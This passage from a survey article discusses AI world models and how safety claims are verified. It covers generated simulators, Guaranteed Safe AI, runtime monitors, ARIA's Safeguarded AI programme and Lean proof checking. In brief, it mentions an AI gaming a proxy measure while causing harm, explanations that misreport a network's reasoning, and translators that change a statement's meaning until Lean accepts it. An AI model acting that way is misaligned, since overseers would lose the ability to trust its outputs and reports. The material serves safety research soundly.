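| Execution | No, the program runs | That the program describes the right situation |
| Structure | Yes, the reference has no crossing with the bridge up | That the reference is right, or that the models agree after more than three moves |
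| Meaning | Only if the list mentions this rule | That anything missing from the list is right |

In all, Djaffal and colleagues analysed 410 programs, each a language model's first attempt:

| Scenarios | Passed execution | Mean structure score | Passed the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 | 0.366 | 135 of 135 |
| Open-ended decisions | 104 of 135 | 0.432 | 105 of 135 |
| Cultural situations | 125 of 140 | 0.553 | over 130 of 140 |

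The structure scores in different rows are not comparable, because the games had complete reference models and the other scenarios had only lists of expected features. Only 28 of the 134 working game programs matched the reference exactly. The programs more often added structure than left it out, whereas in the open-ended decisions four of the five language models mostly left things out. Sending faulty programs back for repair made every game program pass the basic validity checks, but repair can fix only what those checks detect.

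The low scores don't prove that the other 106 game programs were wrong, because there can be several reasonable ways to formalise a game. One program may split a state that another treats as a single state. In the simplest scenarios, which the researchers used to test the method itself, one handwritten model scored only 0.68 although it should have scored close to 1. The scores also depend heavily on the comparison method. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.50 on the games with the main method, but 0.79 with a simpler one that compared lists of features.

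Some of the differences were clearly errors, though. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 made up amounts that the scenario had explicitly ruled out and produced a program with 101 states. The program passed the execution check and the checklist but had a structure score of 0.04.

The checklist results are weak evidence for another reason. Djaffal and colleagues wrote the criteria in advance and had a program apply them. They plan to have people label what each scenario requires, then use those labels to measure how well an AI judge finds omissions and inventions. They have not yet done this, so there are no figures for how well AI judges match human annotators on generated world models.

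The researchers also tried changing only the country named in a scenario. In one scenario, a robot that supports a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the scenario was set in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world with eight states, in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When it was set among Native Americans in the United States, Llama 3.3 wrote a chain of 16 states. A planner would have different options in the two worlds. Djaffal and colleagues don't claim to have shown bias, since nobody has yet judged whether the differences are justified. Some differences may also be due to chance, because the programs often differed even when the researchers repeated an identical request in the game scenarios, with settings meant to minimise randomness.

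### Predicting what a program will do

Instead of writing a reference model, one could ask a second language model to read the program and work out what it would do. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tests this skill with programs in Scratch, a language for building games and animations by stacking blocks. A language model receives a program's current state and an action, and predicts what will change. The model doesn't write the program, and the correct answer comes from running the program.

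In one example game, a basket catches falling fruit. The basket is at position 208, and pressing the right arrow would normally move it 40 steps, to 248, but the edge of the screen stops it at 240, where it touches an apple. The apple disappears, the score goes from 7 to 8, and a penguin changes costume. Six of the 496 values that describe the game change, so a guess that nothing will change is right about 490 of them, or 98.8 per cent. A guess that only the basket's position will change, to 248, is also right about 98.8 per cent of the values, even though the one change it predicts is wrong.

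Lin and Zhang therefore use a stricter measure, which credits a prediction only if it names a value that changes and gives the correct new value. Like the structure score, it combines the share of real changes the model finds with the share of its predicted changes that are right. Both guesses about the basket score zero on this measure.

On 93 artificial test cases with several actions in a row, guessing that nothing changes gets 91.4 per cent of all values right. On 17 other cases, each with a single action that does change something, the same guess scores zero on the strict measure. The best of seven language models scored 30.0 per cent on that measure without the program. All seven improved when given the full program, and the best reached 55.4 per cent. That figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 cases, and it can't be compared directly with the 91.4 per cent, which comes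 from a different measure and different cases.

The models did worse on programs that Scratch users had made. They weren't given the program in this test, and on 72 cases in which something changed, none of the seven predicted a single new value correctly. Having the rules evidently helps a great deal, but these models still made many mistakes in applying them. Their predictions of what a generated simulator would do are poor evidence. Running the simulator is much better, since a computer follows the written rules exactly, but it only shows what the program does. Running `cross_bridge` with the bridge up puts the car at B every time, and someone has to know that this is wrong.

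### Writing out implicit knowledge

Facts and rules are fairly easy to write down, but much of what a language model learns, such as how to weigh evidence or when to suspect a fault, is harder to state. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, propose that AI systems write this out too, so that people can check it. Each piece, called a knowledge object, contains a claim or procedure, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and a record of who has validated it.

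In their example, a programming assistant advises against sharing a single database connection across a busy web service. The knowledge object limits the claim to certain Java applications with more than 100 requests per second and cites 12 reports of past failures. An engineer, Alice, validates it. Six weeks later her colleague Bob hits a fault on a read-only copy of the database and adds an exception to the claim. Later users see both Alice's approval and Bob's correction.

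Liu and colleagues mainly argue that checking advice becomes worthwhile when the result is shared. At present, nobody records earlier checks, so each user has to judge the same advice from scratch. If one engineer's check were recorded, it could serve 99 others. They argue that people could keep up with the work, because only high-stakes claims need expert review and the rest can be labelled as unvalidated. Sharing checks would help most with advice that many people need in similar circumstances, and much less with a knowledge base like GPTKB, where most entities come up fewer than five times. Liu and colleagues have no experimental results yet, and they propose pilot projects over the next one or two years to test whether validated knowledge objects reduce errors.

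A more basic objection is that a system's written account may not match what it uses to reach its answers. Liu and colleagues concede that a language model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer. Suppose a language model were attached to the network that had learned to treat rulers as a sign of skin cancer, and it wrote that irregular borders suggest malignancy. Dermatologists would rightly approve the claim, but the network would still rely on rulers. ChatGPT could state the rule that a queen may not jump over a knight and then break it.

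A validated claim can still be useful to readers. It can also guide the AI system if the system looks it up before answering, though someone would have to test whether the answers depend on it. Treating the claim as a description of what happens inside the network would require the kind of evidence researchers got by editing Othello-GPT's board. The same applies to GPTKB. Correcting a false triple there does not change GPT-5.1, which may well give the old answer again.

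A planner that works directly from a written program avoids this mismatch. Adding the missing precondition to `cross_bridge` changes the plans as well as the text, which is one reason some researchers want audited world models to be a safety requirement.

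## Guaranteed Safe AI: making the world model an audited document

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in safety-critical work should carry a quantitative guarantee, derived from a world model that people can ideally read and audit. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. The paper argues that testing is not enough, since users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. It wants AI to develop as civil engineering did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

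### A guarantee relative to a model

The proposal has three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

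In the town with the lifting bridge, the world model would be a program that tracks the car and the bridge and gives the effect of each action. The specification might be that the car never enters the river. The verifier approves a plan proposed by an AI only if it can prove that the plan keeps the car out of the river in the model.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to check the AI's proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a readable world model may be much easier than making a capable AI readable, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. If so, the verifier need not be as capable as the AI it checks, at least once someone has written the world model.

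They also give a formal definition. Let π be the AI's policy, which chooses actions from past observations, and let s be a state and a an action. Then:

- m(s, a), the world model, gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next;
- ψ(π, m), the specification, is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the policy does in that model;
- V(π, m), the verifier's result, is an estimate of that number or a range that contains it.

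The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within a permissible range. This definition does not refer to the real world. If the world model were the faulty program that lets a car cross a raised bridge, the verifier could produce a valid proof that a plan is safe even though following the plan would send the car into the river.

The specification can also be wrong. "Do no harm" is harder to formalise than "stay out of the river". In one definition that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI chooses a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6 on a well-being scale from 0 to 1, when another treatment would have led to 0.8. The choice was harmful if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5, and no proof can settle what the default should be. Replacing harm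 with something easier to measure is also risky, because a capable AI may find ways to score well on the measure while causing harm.

The proposal ranks verifiers by strength from 0 to 10. The lower levels include ordinary tests and automated searches for failures. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left uncovered. At level 9 it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the whole proof. All these guarantees are still relative to the world model.

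### Who vouches for the model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. At each level, users would have to trust different people or evidence:

| Level | World model | Who would vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Nobody; users have only tests of the AI itself |
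| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Testers who compare its predictions with the world |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which should give enough weight to models that people have made | Indirectly, the scientists whose models serve as the test |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by AI, that people have fully audited | Experts in the subject |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Physicists for the laws, and whoever checks the proof |
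| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody needs to vouch for a model, only for the specification and the proof |

A Level 5 guarantee can be very strong but establishes little about the world. For example, one might prove that a program never signals green in both directions at a crossroads. The proof holds whatever the traffic does, but it doesn't show that the lamps work or that drivers stop at red.

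At Level 2, scientists vouch only for the models used in the test. A generator might give the right weight to every published model of a disease and still be wrong about a disease that nobody has modelled. Level 3 avoids this by having experts read the model itself, so the model can be no larger than they can read carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs, which would belong at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people checked them.

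A system can combine levels. Engineers might have a proof about its sensors but only an expert's model of the people around it. The guarantee for the whole system then depends on the expert's model wherever the specification involves those people.

### Testing machines inside a learned simulator

Level 1 is attractive to developers of robots and self-driving cars because a simulated crash costs almost nothing. They train a network on recordings until it can predict how a scene will change in response to an action, then train and test the robot or car inside those predictions. In the policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Ho and several coauthors expect such models to lower the cost of high-quality simulation, but they conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

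An error in a simulator can carry over to everything built on it. Suppose a simulator gives wet roads the grip of dry ones. A car trained in it learns to brake too late in the rain, then passes its braking test because the test has the same fault. A second manufacturer using the simulator would get the same wrong result. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* discusses how such errors spread to every system trained in a simulator and every certificate based on it. It therefore calls for whoever deploys a system to show before deployment that the simulator is valid for the intended use.

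For the braking test, that would mean measuring real stops on wet roads and comparing them with the simulated ones. The simulator also predicts braking at speeds and on surfaces that nobody has measured, so someone must establish the range of conditions in which it is accurate. Stanford Law School adds that the deployer should be able to say what happens when the machine reaches the limit of that range and who has the authority to stop it. The school also treats the simulator as a target for attack, since someone could corrupt the data that developers use to build it.

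*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why good predictions about recorded traffic are not enough. A network may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what would happen to this car if visibility got worse. Suppose human drivers in the recordings slow down so much in fog that they rarely crash. A simulator trained on these recordings might associate fog with safety and predict no danger for a car that keeps its speed. The medical AI's training data had the same kind of gap for patients on the second drug. Zou argues that assurance needs an explicit account of causes, assumptions and operating limits, which most learned world models don't provide.

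### True without being exact

A world model does not have to be exact to support a guarantee. Suppose the equipment in a server room fails at 60 °C, and the temperature tomorrow will in fact peak at 43 °C. Four models make different claims about the peak:

| Claim about the peak | True? | Implies that the equipment survives? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 41 °C | no | yes, but from a false premise |
| Below 42 °C | no | yes, but from a false premise |
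| Below 50 °C | yes | yes |
| Below 90 °C | yes | no |

The third model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't, such as a peak of 49 °C. It is much less precise than the first, but it supports a valid proof. The fourth is also sound but too cautious to be useful, because the verifier could never approve anything using it.

A world model can safely include hazards that don't exist, such as gales that never come, because they make the verifier stricter. But including options the AI doesn't have makes the verifier more lenient, so a model that lets a car cross a raised bridge is unsafe.

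The same idea extends to probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for a particular probability, so their formal world model returns a set of distributions. Suppose the car must get across the bridge within three attempts with a probability of at least 0.9. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. If engineers know only that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, the verifier must use the worst case, 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, and can still approve the plan. If the range is 0.5 to 0.9, the worst case is about 0.88, and the verifier must reject the plan.

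Wider ranges are therefore safer, but they make the system less useful. They also protect people only if they contain the true probability. If engineers settle on 0.6 to 0.8 and the true probability is 0.5, the plan is approved even though it doesn't meet the requirement.

### A small error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. The policy will then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

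(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and 864,000 steps in a day. For these two periods the formula gives:

| ε | 1,000 steps | 864,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | almost 0% |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 42% |
| 0.00000001 | 99.999% | 99.1% |

A figure of 37 per cent is the most the proof can guarantee. The system may fail less often than the other 63 per cent of the time, because many errors in a model do no harm. The formula also requires that, if the model has been right so far, the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε. If engineers know only the average error rate at each step, and errors at different steps can depend on one another in any way, the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero when ε = 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps.

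The formula doesn't show how to find ε. One way is to test the model. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is no more than 0.000001, engineers would need about 3 million independent steps without an error, since 0.999999 to the power of 3 million is about 0.05. At ten steps a second, that would take 83 hours, but consecutive steps are far from independent. The scene around a car on a motorway barely changes in a tenth of a second, so the steps would have to come from many different situations.

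The result would also hold only for conditions like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection to ordinary safety tests: people might, for example, drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. If ε comes from tests, the guarantee has the same weakness. The proof is still useful because it covers every combination of events the model allows, including many that no tester would try. Engineers could also reuse a well-tested model for each new AI instead of repeating all the tests.

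Another approach is to keep measuring the gap between the model and the world while the system learns. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes this as a vision rather than a finished method. In its example, a warehouse delivery robot learns mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a little-used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The model's average error would look low because nearly all the data come from the corridor. Delgrange wants a separate estimate for each part of the world, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. He notes that existing estimates are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same or that the system has already explored everything.

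### Can anyone write a good enough model?

Critics of the proposal argue that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software follows its design, but not that the spacecraft will land safely. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require a simulation of the human body and an impossibly detailed measurement of its starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote. They write that even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Those facts would have to come from data, with a cautious allowance for what is unknown.

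Defenders reply that safety seldom requires an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. The screen would also reject some useful gene therapies because it overapproximates the danger. This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but the guarantee holds only if the list of proteins is complete and the predictions about each pair err on the side of caution. The screen also doesn't cover toxins or crop diseases, and even its defenders consider it beyond current methods.

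Some sceptics think that building a readable world model with enough predictive power is unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. They argue that caution can't make up for poor prediction. Suppose an AI writes a program, and the verifier must decide whether it exploits an unknown security flaw. If the world model can't distinguish an attack from ordinary code, the verifier has to reject both, and nobody can run any of the AI's programs.

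Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that a world model only needs to predict what the specification mentions. For example, an engineer can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain strength without modeling the climate. This helps more when the specification is narrow. A small model may be enough to prove that an AI sends data only through one approved channel, but a proof that it never harms anyone could depend on almost anything in the world.

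People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing what people might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. Suppose a pedestrian stands 4 metres from a car's path and can move at no more than 2 metres a second. She needs at least two seconds to reach it, so a car that will be past in 1.5 seconds is safe whatever she intends. But on a crowded street, the same rule might never let the car move. This approach does not help with a chatbot, because there is no comparable limit on how a reader might react to a sentence.

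Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is powerful enough to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to build accurate models of the world. This resembles the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which derives a world model from an agent's competence. However, people may not be able to read and audit an accurate model inside an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Doing so makes errors easier to find, but the assumptions may still be false.

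Critics also complain that supporters discuss closed, well-understood systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI when explaining why it matters. Supporters accept that the method doesn't suit chatbots, but argue that guarantees for power grids, supply chains and critical software would still be valuable. That is reasonable, but such guarantees would not cover many of the general systems whose dangers motivated the proposal.

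The two sides also disagree about how much AI can help. Sceptics expect it to speed up proofs much more than modelling, since scientists have already spent decades on models of cells and brains. Supporters expect AI to draft models, criticise specifications and suggest cases that people have missed, while people audit the results. The game programs that Djaffal and colleagues collected nearly always ran but often had the wrong structure, which gives some support to both sides.

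### Watching the model in operation

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI system while it runs, for signs that its world model is inaccurate. The safety guarantee depends on that model being accurate, so it makes sense to keep checking it. Critics approve of the monitoring but argue that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary. That objection succeeds only against someone who promises certainty about the world.

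If the monitor finds a problem, switching the system off may not be safe. A moving car, for example, still needs a driver. The proposal therefore includes a simpler backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Engineers then need to show only that the backup can still take over, not that the main AI always drives well.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and the backup can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is

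v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must hand over to the backup before an obstacle is less than 42 metres away. On ice, the car might lose only 2 metres per second of speed each second. It would then need 100 metres to stop, and a handover at 42 metres would come far too late. So the monitor also relies on a world model, though a much smaller one.

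*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on safety engineering, which expects developers to understand almost completely how a critical system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so the paper recommends guards with simple models that engineers can fully check, such as automatic emergency braking within a limited set of conditions.

A simple guard can be disruptive. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car's main system detects an object on the road, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency system that identifies the object only as an obstruction would brake hard at the last moment. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a third system between the two, which detects the object earlier and has the car change lanes just in case. Its model also comes from machine learning, so it can't guarantee safety, but it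 should make emergency stops rarer. The third system works best if it tends to fail in different situations from the main system, which is hard to demonstrate.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a way to check the main model continuously. The car would use its world model to predict what the sensors will report next, then compare the prediction with the actual reading. Most perception systems instead start with camera images and work out which objects are there. The car would use small errors to adjust the model. A large error, which they call a surprise, would trigger a slower process that reconsiders the situation or tries a different model. For instance, if the car expects an empty lane and the camera shows an obstruction, something in the model must be wrong.

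Prediction errors are useful because they come from comparing predictions with what actually happens, so nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. But they reveal only mistakes that affect what the system encounters. For the delivery system whose trips all began at the depot, the mistakes in its map would never cause a prediction error. With an irreversible accident, the first large error may come too late to prevent it. Monitoring therefore works best for gradual changes, such as a sensor slowly getting dirty, and for hazards the system can detect while it still has time to respond.

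### ARIA's programme

The largest test of the proposal so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal, launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, a co-author, now directs it.

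ARIA originally planned to build mathematical tools, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in business and in safety-critical work. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the change. General-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the tools. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

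ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes such as the flow of electricity through a grid. Projects from the first phase can finish, and a few may get extensions. Researchers on one first-phase project have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes those people described. The applications work now focuses on cybersecurity. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack those components.

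ARIA says it made the move because cyberattacks are urgent, but a world model is also easier to get right for software. For a program that translates code from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a model that consists of the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do, with no need to model a human body or the weather. Such a model can still be wrong, and attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software may assume, for example, that memory always returns what the program stored there.

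As of mid-2026, ARIA had not announced a finished system with the kind of guarantee the programme aims for. The best precedent Ammann cites is HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. HACMS showed that proofs can make real software more secure, but it did not depend on a model of society or biology, and the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

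Under the revised plan, Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For climate science, epidemiology and economics, she suggests that it may be necessary to verify whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct. This is a much weaker standard, because a perfectly consistent model of an epidemic can still have the wrong infection rate.

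If AI systems write most of the models and proofs, people will have less to check, but more will depend on what they do check. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people must audit these carefully. The plan therefore includes tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But an AI that chooses which cases to show may miss the same ones as the AI that wrote the model. Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well-intentioned the systems are.

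Auditors also have to confirm that a proof applies to the system in use. A company might have a valid proof for one version of a program and run another, or install the right program on a machine that someone has tampered with. Ammann mentions cryptography and secure supply chains as partial answers, but says both need more work for this purpose. The proofs should need much less human attention, however long they are, because a small program can check every step.

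## Machine-written proofs and the small program that checks them

The small program that checks a proof is part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. One widely used proof assistant is called Lean, and a complete theorem in it can be very short:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" follows. The second line is the proof, which takes the second half of h, then the first half, and joins them. To check it, Lean works out what each piece proves. Since h proves "p and q", h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so joining them in that order proves "q and p". That matches the statement, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the second line were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, it would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject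 it.

Lean accepts a proof only if it passes a check by the kernel, a program of a few thousand lines that applies fixed rules. The kernel has no information about whether the propositions p and q are about prime numbers or rain. Authors seldom write out every step, so other parts of Lean search for the missing ones. A mistake in that search can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the completed proof.

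The kernel checks long proofs the same way it checks short ones. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean. The kernel could not have found that proof, and nobody is likely to read all of it, but a wrong step would fail the same test as a wrong step in `swap`. So a checker of formal proofs does not have to be more capable than the system it checks.

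Accepting a checked proof still requires some trust. The kernel must be free of serious bugs, although a user can also check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The proof must not contain a gap, which Lean permits with the keyword `sorry`, or rely on an axiom added for convenience, but Lean can list both. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement might still be true.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

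noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model, each with a machine-checkable formal proof. Scientific American reported that, within days, experts complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, does not test whether a theorem is new.

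On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and concedes that some results without Lean proofs could be flawed.

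Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day of their release. It also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A kernel would catch a sign error in a formal proof, but more than half of the main results have no formal proof.

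By late November, most verdicts reported in the press were about the whole collection rather than particular theorems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without Lean versions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas saw the start of a new era. An independent advisory group helped OpenAI plan the release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group does not regard its participation as validation.

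Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. It would appear to have solved 374 problems, but 74 of those solutions, about one in five, would be wrong. A full list of the problems would help outsiders judge how likely a convincing proof is to be wrong in each field. Results with Lean proofs don't have this weakness, because a proof that passes Lean's check is valid however many attempts failed before it.

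Outsiders can't run a checker on a secret proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to establish whether a theory central to particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

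### When a statement means something else

A kernel confirms that a proof fits the formal statement. It does not confirm that the statement means what a reader thinks it means, and even simple arithmetic can mislead. For any numbers a and b, it seems obvious that

a − b + b = a.

But Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so its designers made subtraction return 0 whenever the true answer would be negative:

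| a | b | a − b in Lean | a − b + b | Equal to a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The equation is therefore false in Lean unless one adds the condition that b is no larger than a. This is fairly harmless, because the author will notice when the proof fails. The convention is more dangerous when it makes a proof succeed. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no account can be overdrawn, and an engineer writes that balance − withdrawal ≥ 0 for all natural numbers. Lean accepts a one-line proof. But if a customer with £30 withdraws £100, Lean calculates a balance of 0 when the account is actually £70 overdrawn.

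Bastounis and colleagues give a more mathematical example. Suppose an author defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator can use this function to define n, set r = 1/(n + 1), and get Lean to accept a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the original claim was about a number that does not exist.

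Using a more general version of this example, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always decide whether such a definition refers to anything. The problem is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, which is already impossible in general. No automatic translator can therefore handle every text correctly, but the result still allows a cautious one that requires a proof that n exists before using it and gives up when it can't find one.

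### How often machines translate faithfully

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems preserve a statement's meaning when they translate it into Lean. The systems had to translate 227 statements, but not their proofs, from university textbooks on algebra, analysis and topology. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and if two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. On a random sample of another system's translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

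For the two newest models in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge:

| Translator | Compiles | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

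Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages and letting it try again raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges' test also rose, from 9 to 76. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can pass by changing the meaning, since Lean has no access to the original sentence.

Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations from the version with all three tools and confirmed 54 as errors by majority vote. At least 27 per cent of that version's compiling translations therefore misstated the original. In one case, the textbook stated that a nonempty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix without one as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in the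 translation, but it does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

The newer models seem to do much better than their acceptance rate suggests. Two AI systems reviewed the 54 compiling translations by Astra and Opus that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found translation errors in only four. They blamed most of the other rejections on GPT-5.2. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Opus was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the textbooks may have been in the training data of both Astra and Opus.

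When errors are rare, most of a judge's rejections can be mistaken, as in the example of an AI judge for GPTKB. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of the translations that compile are wrong, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are correct, but if only 1 per cent are wrong, just 8 per cent of its rejections are correct. As translators improve, an unchanged judge produces mostly false alarms, and people have to sort through them to find the few real errors.

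Whole books are harder to formalise than single statements, because definitions and results depend on one another. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined that book and could not find a single accurately formalised statement.

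One sensible response is for people to focus on checking the statements. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems does this by carefully reviewing each new problem and verifying the solutions automatically. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but the reader also has to know the definitions it uses, including what they return in cases such as 0 − 1.

### The proof in the paper and the proof in Lean

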